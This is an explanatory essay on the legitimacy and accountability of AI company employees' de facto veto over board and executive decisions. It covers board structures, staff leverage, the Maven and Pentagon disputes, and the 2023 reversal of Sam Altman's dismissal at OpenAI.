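# Legitimacy and accountability of employee veto power over AI company decisions

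## Who decides at an AI company, and why staff can resist

Employee veto power is the ability of a company's staff to stop a decision, whether or not any rule gives them that right. In a hypothetical case, the board of a company that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, concludes that a new system is too dangerous and orders work on it to stop. Most of the staff threaten to leave for a competitor, so the board gives way and the work resumes. People disagree about employee veto power because the staff's threat could be seen either as a safeguard or as a way to defeat one.

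Suppose a board orders a halt to work on an AI system and the staff force it to back down. On one view, the staff defeated accountability, since the directors had the authority to order a halt and that authority exists for occasions like this. On another, the staff corrected an error, since the people who build a system understand its dangers better than part-time directors do. If instead the board wants to release the system and the staff refuse, many people's sympathies will switch sides, although the staff have the same power in both cases. OpenAI went through something close to the first case in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reports that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had threatened to quit.

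### The formal chain of decision

Executives run a company day to day. They set the research agenda, decide when a product is ready, and hire and fire staff. The board of directors, usually a small group that meets occasionally, appoints and can remove the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the directors. Employees carry out what the executives decide, and in an ordinary American company they have no vote on who the directors or executives are.

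Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in someone else's interest. In a conventional company, they owe that duty to the corporation and its shareholders, who can vote directors out if they think the board has decided badly. OpenAI's board in 2023 instead governed a nonprofit that controlled the commercial business, and its primary fiduciary duty, under its charter, was to humanity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board and no vote to remove its members. Confino recounts that Microsoft's chief executive learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did.

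OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Each also has a controlling body whose job is to look after the mission (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and removes the commercial company's directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can appoint a majority of the board.

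Anthropic described its chain of authority in unusual detail when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement doesn't specify how much profit to give up for a given amount of safety, so decisions depend heavily on who the directors are and who chose them.

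Under the plan in the filing, ordinary investors will have little say in that choice. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that will carry 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not pick. Everyone who buys stock on the exchange will split the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that these buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, trustees and founders choose directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how Anthropic builds and releases its models.

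*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats as of October 2026, before any sale of shares to the public, and none belonged to the staff. Common shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred shares elected one. The trust had four seats, one of them empty, so its directors made up half of the six sitting members, and the chief executive could break a tie.

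Anthropic plans to give its employees a limited vote. When the offering closes, it will authorise a separate class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, with no economic value and a vote only on "certain limited matters". Press reports a month before the filing described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues (Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the full filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the employees' vote matters a good deal in disputes between the founders and the trust. Either way, it gives employees no say over whether to train, release or halt a model.

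### Shares as part of pay

Many employees do have a financial stake in the company. Their equity consists of shares, options to buy shares, or similar claims whose value rises and falls with the company's. Employees usually earn it in stages over several years, a process called vesting, and those who leave early forfeit whatever has not vested. While a company is private, its employees have no open market on which to sell, so their equity is hard to turn into cash. A tender offer is an arranged sale that lets them sell some of their shares. A stock market listing lets employees sell on a larger scale, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions that staff could sell equity they have earned as one effect of Anthropic's plan.

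The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports Wall Street Journal figures for OpenAI's workforce of roughly 4,000. The $1.5 million average is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public. Stock pay came to 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with around 6% across a comparison group of 18 companies. Equity on this scale gives employees a large personal interest in the board's decisions, but where founders or a nonprofit hold the controlling votes, it gives them hardly any formal means of influencing those decisions.

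### Where the leverage comes from

Staff do have bargaining power, which *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), borrowing from labour economics, defines as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Even when a board clearly has the legal right to order something, whether the order has any effect depends on staff who could be working elsewhere within a month.

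Staff can resist mostly because few people have the experience to advance the largest AI models, and every leading company wants to hire them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said years ago, in a remark Belfield quotes, that researchers can "vote with their feet" because there are not enough of them to go around. Competition for them has since become much fiercer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that it drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Curi also reports that an investor in OpenAI now believes chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

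High pay also extends well beyond a few stars. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. These figures imply a workforce of about 5,300, paid an average of nearly $1.3 million a year each. The total is only about a tenth of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for the same quarter. Anthropic could afford to pay its staff more, but replacing them at short notice with an equally capable team would be harder, whatever it offered. High pay doesn't reliably keep people either. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

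An average is a poor guide to any one person's leverage, though. Curi writes of "a small cadre" of elite researchers, and most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees do not belong to it. A company can replace an accountant or a recruiter, and probably most of its engineers if they leave one at a time. These employees gain leverage when so many threaten to leave together that the company could not function while it replaced them. A handful of leading scientists may have similar leverage on their own.

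Rival companies satisfy the other half of the definition because they reduce what an employee loses by leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar workers from joining a competitor. During the 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that anyone at OpenAI who wanted to move would be welcome at Microsoft, so staff could threaten to resign without facing unemployment. Unvested equity still gives employees some reason to stay, but Curi lists favourable vesting terms among the perks of top researchers, and these terms weaken that reason for the people whose departure would hurt the company most.

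Departing employees also take knowledge with them. The company owns its code and its model weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, and employees who leave may not copy either. But a good part of what makes a research group productive was never written down, such as which promising ideas failed, why a training run went wrong, and whose judgement to trust on a given problem. Karen Brenner of New York University raised this point with Confino in 2023, asking where a company's technology resides once its people leave. Her colleague Vasant Dhar said the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". That overstates the legal position, since patents, code and weights would have stayed with the company, but it is about right for know-how.

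AI products also need constant upkeep, which Belfield gave in 2020 as one reason management cannot easily wait out a dispute. A model that nobody improves for a few months falls behind its competitors, and customers can switch. Belfield thought that depending on the general public made technology companies even more vulnerable. That argument applies more to ChatGPT than to Anthropic, whose strength is in sales to businesses. It is uncertain how long staff will keep this leverage, because the companies are trying to automate AI research, and a company that needed fewer researchers would have less to fear from losing them.

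It is harder to establish how much staff gain from their leverage in ordinary times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But this is the employees' own account of their influence. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies pointed to political backlash, which would have pushed executives the same way even without internal dissent. OpenAI also dismissed three employees around the same time for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Being hard to replace gives staff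 leverage as a group, because the company could not survive losing 700 people, but it does not protect every individual.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard terms for this kind of resistance. Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it from inside by complaint, argument, petition or organised pressure. Hirschman applied the terms to customers and citizens as well as workers, and they suit an AI laboratory well because its employees are well placed to use both. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, chose exit in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices when leaving. Several colleagues who endorsed the criticism and kept their jobs were using voice, as were the more than 1,000 AI company employees who, by Curi's count, backed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

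Voice and exit can each work alone, but voice is more effective when employees could also leave. Managers can more easily ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere else to go than from someone with three job offers, even if that person never mentions them. In their 2023 letter, OpenAI employees explicitly combined the two by making a demand and threatening a mass departure if the board refused. Exit alone is a less precise way to object. An employee who resigns quietly may register an objection but loses any further chance to press it.

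Judging whether the staff in the opening case did right takes two more terms. Legitimacy means having a justified claim to make or block a decision, as distinct from the ability to do so. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Both are independent of good judgement. Employees might have every right to resign in protest, yet be wrong about the danger and never have to explain themselves to anyone. They might also be right about the danger but have no better claim to decide the matter than the directors they overruled.

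## What counts as an employee veto

A president who refuses to sign a bill has a veto in the everyday sense. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) used the term "veto player" more broadly, for any person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A small party in a coalition government is a veto player if its departure would topple the government, even though no constitution mentions it. By the same reasoning, an AI company's staff have a veto over a decision if the company cannot carry it out against their will.

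Much of what employees do to influence a company falls short of a veto. Executives can listen to advice and ignore it. Protest brings bad publicity and lowers morale, but they may decide to accept that. The "pacing the frontier" petition had 394 signatures from OpenAI alone, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI's leaders could hardly miss a petition of that size, but they needed the signatories' consent only if those people were also prepared to stop work.

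One person's resignation is rarely a veto either, and two resignations over Google's Pentagon contracts in 2026 did not change the company's decision. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left in June over the new contracts. Google's military work was still going on four months later, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind for much the same reason, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

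Reversal power, the ability to undo a decision already taken, goes further than a veto. OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023 to get Altman reinstated. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) uses the term "agenda setter" for a veto player who can make take-it-or-leave-it proposals to the others. Someone who can only refuse has to choose between the proposal and the status quo, while an agenda setter can choose the proposal they like best among those the others would accept. Staff who can tell a board to reinstate a chief executive or lose its workforce are in a similar position.

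### Kinds of veto

An employee veto can be formal, based on law, a charter or a contract, or de facto, based on the harm to the company if staff leave. Tsebelis defines formal vetoes strictly and doesn't count, for instance, the upper houses of the British and Austrian parliaments, because the lower house can eventually overrule them. In some countries workers have a recognised veto over wages, because the government settles them only with the agreement of labour and business representatives. Staff at the leading AI companies have no comparable right over decisions to train or release a model.

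Employees with a de facto veto are closer to the interest groups and well-placed individuals whom Tsebelis accepts as veto players despite their lack of formal standing. His example is the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who blocked nominations and policies of two presidents. Tsebelis calls the existence of such players "quite idiosyncratic", since it depends on the issue, the balance of forces at the time and sometimes the personality of whoever holds the post. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to rely on employees. A charter can state who holds a veto and over what, but the strength of a de facto veto depends on how many people would leave and how fast the company could replace them, which neither side knows until someone tests it. If the company could recover within six months, then strictly speaking the staff can only delay a decision, like the House of Lords,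 although executives in a close race may give in to avoid the delay.

Vetoes also differ in whether they can make a company act as well as stop it. A safety officer who may halt a training run but not order one to continue has a stop-only right, and some proposals for giving employees formal power take this form. Staff who threaten mass resignation can use the threat to make a company either cancel a release or go ahead with one. An engineer who personally declines to work on a weapon is in a weaker but safer position, since he or she can only withhold labour.

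It also matters whether the whole workforce holds the veto or only a few researchers. Tsebelis assumes that a group gives or refuses its agreement by majority vote, but a company's staff have no such procedure. They don't need one when almost everyone signs a letter, as at OpenAI in 2023. But if five scientists have the same leverage because the company cannot train its next model without them, they represent only themselves. Expertise doesn't always give employees such leverage, though. OpenAI dismissed Korbak even though he had been its technical contact for the outside evaluator METR during the investigation of a serious security incident.

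### When the board has ordered a halt

A veto keeps a policy in place, but it doesn't always keep things as they are. If a change to a tax rate is vetoed, the rate stays the same. But an AI company in the middle of training a model keeps training it unless someone decides to stop. If the board orders a halt and the staff block it, a month later the company has a more capable model, which is what the board wanted to prevent. An employee veto can therefore speed up development compared with what the board ordered, as in this case, or slow the technology's spread, as when staff block a release.

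Tsebelis wrote that "default solution", meaning whatever happens if the parties fail to agree, would be more accurate than "status quo", but he kept the familiar term for convenience. This does little harm in a study of legislatures, where the default is usually the existing law, but in an AI company the default is usually further development. He also declined to treat stability as good in itself, since people who dislike the status quo will want a system that can change it quickly. Describing employee power as a brake calls for the same caution, because staff slow the company only when the decision they block would have taken it further or faster.

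The status quo can also change. Once a halt has lasted a month, it is the status quo, and staff who force a restart are using reversal power, even though they might send the board the same letter they would have sent on the first day. Naming the decision staff opposed and what happened instead is therefore more informative than asking whether they preserved the status quo.

### Project Maven, 2018

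Google agreed in September 2017 to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. When employees learned of the work, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their letter, which Global News reproduced, demanded that Google cancel the project and that it publish and enforce a policy never to build "warfare technology". The employees were therefore trying to compel Google to adopt a policy as well as to stop a project.

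According to Belfield, about 3,000 people had signed by April 2018. By the start of June, more than 4,000 had signed and at least a dozen employees had resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google's parent company employed more than 80,000 people at the time, so perhaps one in twenty signed. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google thus completed the contract that the signatories wanted it to cancel, but did not renew it. In June 2018 it also published AI principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

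There is good evidence that staff caused Google not to renew the Maven contract. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, described Google as "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees". Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reported that three people who attended the meeting recalled Greene saying the backlash had been bad for the company. Greene also reminded staff that Maven had always been an 18-month contract, but this explains only when it ended, not why Google would refuse another. Her division was still interested in military work and was pursuing a far larger Pentagon cloud contract, and Google did not withdraw from that bidding until October.

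Google's staff had compelled the company to make the weapons pledge, but Google removed it from its principles in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). No contract or charter bound the company to keep the pledge, so it lasted only as long as executives thought it worth keeping.

### The Pentagon's terms, 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", backing Anthropic's limits and urging their own companies to hold to them too.

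Neither company did. OpenAI had said publicly that it shared Anthropic's red lines, but then signed an agreement allowing all lawful use. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Employees can claim some credit for that concession, but it is hard to say how much because customers were applying pressure at the same time.

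Google's staff got less. Nearly 600 signed another letter when news of a similar deal leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, Nolan reports. Google signed the deal anyway and told employees that it "proudly" worked with the US military. Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, also reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with a lawful government use.

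Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, a direct message to the chief executive when nobody else was replying, and a proposed framework that nobody evaluated. Turner had expertise and unusual access to senior people but could not stop the company from signing.

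Since Maven, it had become riskier for Google to refuse the government and probably less risky to refuse its own staff. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees once used to organise. Some staff did not know about the new deal. Google's executives could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. They had just seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and order the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

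Anthropic's own staff probably did not exercise a veto in the dispute. Nolan presents the refusal as the company's position and describes no internal revolt behind it, and the people who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" worked for its competitors. Anthropic's executives may well have considered how many people they would lose by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but without evidence that this changed their minds, it is more likely that staff supported a decision their leaders wanted to make anyway. That support may have made it easier for the company to hold out, at considerable cost, and to challenge the Pentagon's designation in court.

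### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future is a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. It had announced that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the group said in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. The money had not arrived by the end of June.

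Employees raised the matter in May at a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. One of them told Transformer that they pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the group (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). The article doesn't report how many employees took part, and the demand it describes is milder than asking Brockman to keep his money.

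On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI described Brockman's support for the group as personal and said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times made the message public on 30 September.

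Lovely's title credits employees with forcing the change, and Brockman's message partly supports that, because in it he expresses regret about the effect on colleagues. But the payment was already overdue when staff confronted Lehane. Brockman had also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, and he told staff in June that he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship". He evidently had concerns of his own, although months of criticism from colleagues may have helped produce them.

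Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, stresses the wider public backlash instead. Public opinion had turned against AI, but Yildirim's most specific examples of hostility to the super PAC, a July magazine article and a September letter by about 100 Democratic campaign workers, came too late to explain a message sent in June. The Guardrails Alliance attributes the reversal to pressure from both inside and outside the company, but it is a rival super PAC to which OpenAI employees have donated, so it has an obvious interest in that explanation.

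It is also unclear whose decision this was. If the gift was personal, as OpenAI maintains, the staff at most changed how an executive spent his own money. Transformer found that the head of an affiliated group had named OpenAI among his funders, but both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied the claim. A clearer example of a company decision is OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Employees expressed disappointment, and within weeks OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, though political backlash could also explain the change.

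### A test for any case

The test for an employee veto is whether the company would still have changed course if its employees had been willing to stay and do the work whatever their leaders chose. The test assumes that everything else, including the press, customers and competitors, stayed the same. With such employees, Google would very probably have sought more work on Maven in 2018. Anthropic would probably have refused the Pentagon's terms anyway. Brockman might have withheld the money or paid it late, and the evidence does not settle which.

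Failed resistance is easier to judge. Google's staff resisted the 2026 deal but the decision stood, so they had no veto over it. The hardest cases are those in which nobody protests. If executives drop a plan because they expect their best researchers to leave over it, those researchers have exercised a veto, perhaps without ever hearing of the plan.

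## OpenAI, November 2023: staff reverse a board decision

Altman's dismissal and return is the clearest and best-documented case so far of staff at a leading AI company using reversal power. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The lawsuit revealed private texts, emails and sworn testimony about the crisis. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

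### The dismissal

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes that the charter also let them halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. Microsoft had to approve certain "major decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure, but GeekWire's examples do not include choosing the chief executive.

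Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he thought it unfeasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions go away.

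On Thursday 16 November, the three independent directors and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night and Altman at noon on Friday. Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard, which was more notice than the press reported at the time. The public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the board had lost confidence in him (Fortune, 2023). It gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

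### The weekend

Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers resigned in protest that same Friday night. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. By Saturday afternoon, investors were also trying to bring Altman back.

That evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Smith wrote that Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to register on Monday morning, and that the company would fund it to support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion.

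OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer fits the board's duty to humanity, but it alarmed people whose work and savings were in the company, and staff quoted it against the board in their letter. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but that these were not among them. Fortune (2023) reports that, according to Toner, a company lawyer told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once.

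Sutskever recalled that the directors also briefly considered a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He did not know which side had raised it. He opposed the merger and thought the other directors were much more receptive, but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board again refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. The Information reported at 12:17 on Monday morning that Nadella had said Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft, and at 6:49 that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit. Both briefings are listed beside the site's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

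### The letter

The signatories objected mainly to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They wanted all the current directors to resign, Altman and Brockman to be reinstated, and two new lead independent directors to be appointed. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* names their candidates as Bret Taylor, a technology executive with close ties to Altman, and Will Hurd, a politician and former board member. These demands would not have given the staff a say in any later decision.

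The signatories said that if the board refused, they would leave "imminently" for the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. But the letter also said they "may choose to resign", so signing it did not commit anyone to leaving.

Published counts of the signatures differ mainly because reporters took them at different times on the same day. The journalist Kara Swisher posted an early version with 505 names and put the workforce at 700. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed by Monday afternoon. Silicon Republic counted 599 names on the circulating copy when about 700 employees had already signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the latest exact count, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of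 Monday.

### Altman's return

Sutskever had signed Monday's letter, but Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held out. On Tuesday, while Shear talked to them, Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text about who should sit on a new board. Altman eventually proposed Taylor, D'Angelo and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, with himself as chief executive but not as a director. Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

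Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The staff got their chief executive back, but not everything else they had asked for. D'Angelo kept his seat, Hurd did not get one, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately returned to the board. The remaining directors evidently still had some bargaining power, even after 97% of the staff had threatened to leave.

### An incompetent and unexplained decision

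On the most favourable view, the staff corrected a serious mistake. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Sutskever, who had wanted Altman removed. He testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". He had believed what Murati told him without checking it with the other people involved, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it "didn't occur to me". He also did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the potential witnesses named in his memo.

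The law firm WilmerHale reached similar conclusions after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had dismissed Altman without a full inquiry, without notice to key stakeholders and without letting him answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

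But WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss him. A board may still dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. OpenAI released only a summary of the report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

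Later testimony supports the board's complaint more than its methods. In May 2026 Toner told the court about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). She had already given an example on a podcast in 2024, saying that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release and learned of it on Twitter (*OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman denied the central charge, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

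The staff knew very little of this when they signed, partly because Murati did not tell them. Her name came first on the letter, although she had supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team what part she had played (Hayden Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, The Verge). According to Toner, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board did more to "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought that Murati could have legitimized it herself, but said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would decide the outcome.

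The directors still bear most of the blame for the staff's ignorance. They could have given at least one example, or prepared Murati to defend the decision before they announced it. Given what they had been told, employees had good reason to distrust the dismissal but little reason to conclude that Altman should stay. Their complaint about the process would have justified demanding an explanation or an independent inquiry. They demanded his reinstatement instead, and the inquiry came afterwards.

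### The share sale and the pressure to sign

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with other investors, was going to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The tender offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and nobody had yet transferred any money. Fortune (2023) wrote on 20 November that the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman returned, so even an employee who cared only about selling shares would have had a strong reason to sign the letter.

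In December 2023, Business Insider reported that the threat to join Microsoft had been largely a bluff. Employees saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving there, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Equity packages at OpenAI were typically worth $2 million over four years. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft* reports that Microsoft had promised only verbally to match employees' pay, and that some of them doubted it would. Several outlets repeated the story, but all relied on Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff.

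Some of those employees also said they had felt pressure to sign. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* summarises a similar account that Toner gave in 2024. She said staff had been told that either Altman would return with a new board or OpenAI would be destroyed. She also said many were afraid to oppose Altman because he had a history of retaliating against critics. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she lost her board seat in the dispute, but her point about fear is more plausible because the signatories' names were published, and a missing name could be noticed once most of the company had signed. The increase from 505 signatures to 747 is therefore weaker evidence of what employees independently believed than the first 505 are.

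Self-interest does not explain everything, though. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. His stake in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion in 2026, is a reason to doubt him, but he had also risked its value by voting to dismiss Altman. Some employees signed even though they could lose their US work visas by resigning, according to a news story that plawiuk (2023) reposted. They might have been loyal to Altman, or confident that the board would give way before anyone had to leave.

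Sutskever more likely signed to save the company than because he had stopped believing his own memo about Altman. In a public message on Monday, he said that he regretted his part in the board's actions and had "never intended to harm OpenAI", and he promised to do all he could to reunite the company. At trial in 2026, he confirmed that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

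Many of his colleagues probably reasoned in a similar way. If they thought OpenAI would collapse without Altman, their shares, jobs and the work they believed in all depended on his return. The tender offer gave them a strong interest in the outcome, but no one can tell from a signature which of these mattered most to the person who signed.

### Microsoft and the investors

Some of those involved credit or blame Microsoft for much of the outcome. Musk's lawsuit alleged that the company had helped to engineer a "coup". Toner's claim was more limited. She testified that Microsoft's offer of jobs "changed the calculus for us" because it made the threat of mass resignation much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

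Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave, and that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". He also did not want them to start a new company or join a competitor. The timing partly supports him, because researchers had resigned on Friday night and others were promising to follow before Microsoft said anything in public. Although Microsoft did not start the revolt, it gave hundreds of people somewhere to go together and promised to cover what they would lose, which few other companies could have done over a weekend.

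The private messages also make the letter look less spontaneous than it did in 2023. Over Sunday night and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the letter from employees. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the board members "don't care if everyone quits". Later that morning she told Scott, at Microsoft, that they were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had "signed our petition". These messages show coordination, but they do not show that Altman or Microsoft wrote the letter or that the signatories were insincere.

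Microsoft had its clearest influence over who would govern OpenAI next. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a less heavily redacted version of Tuesday's messages, which shows Microsoft executives discussing possible directors with Altman. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven dispute. Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

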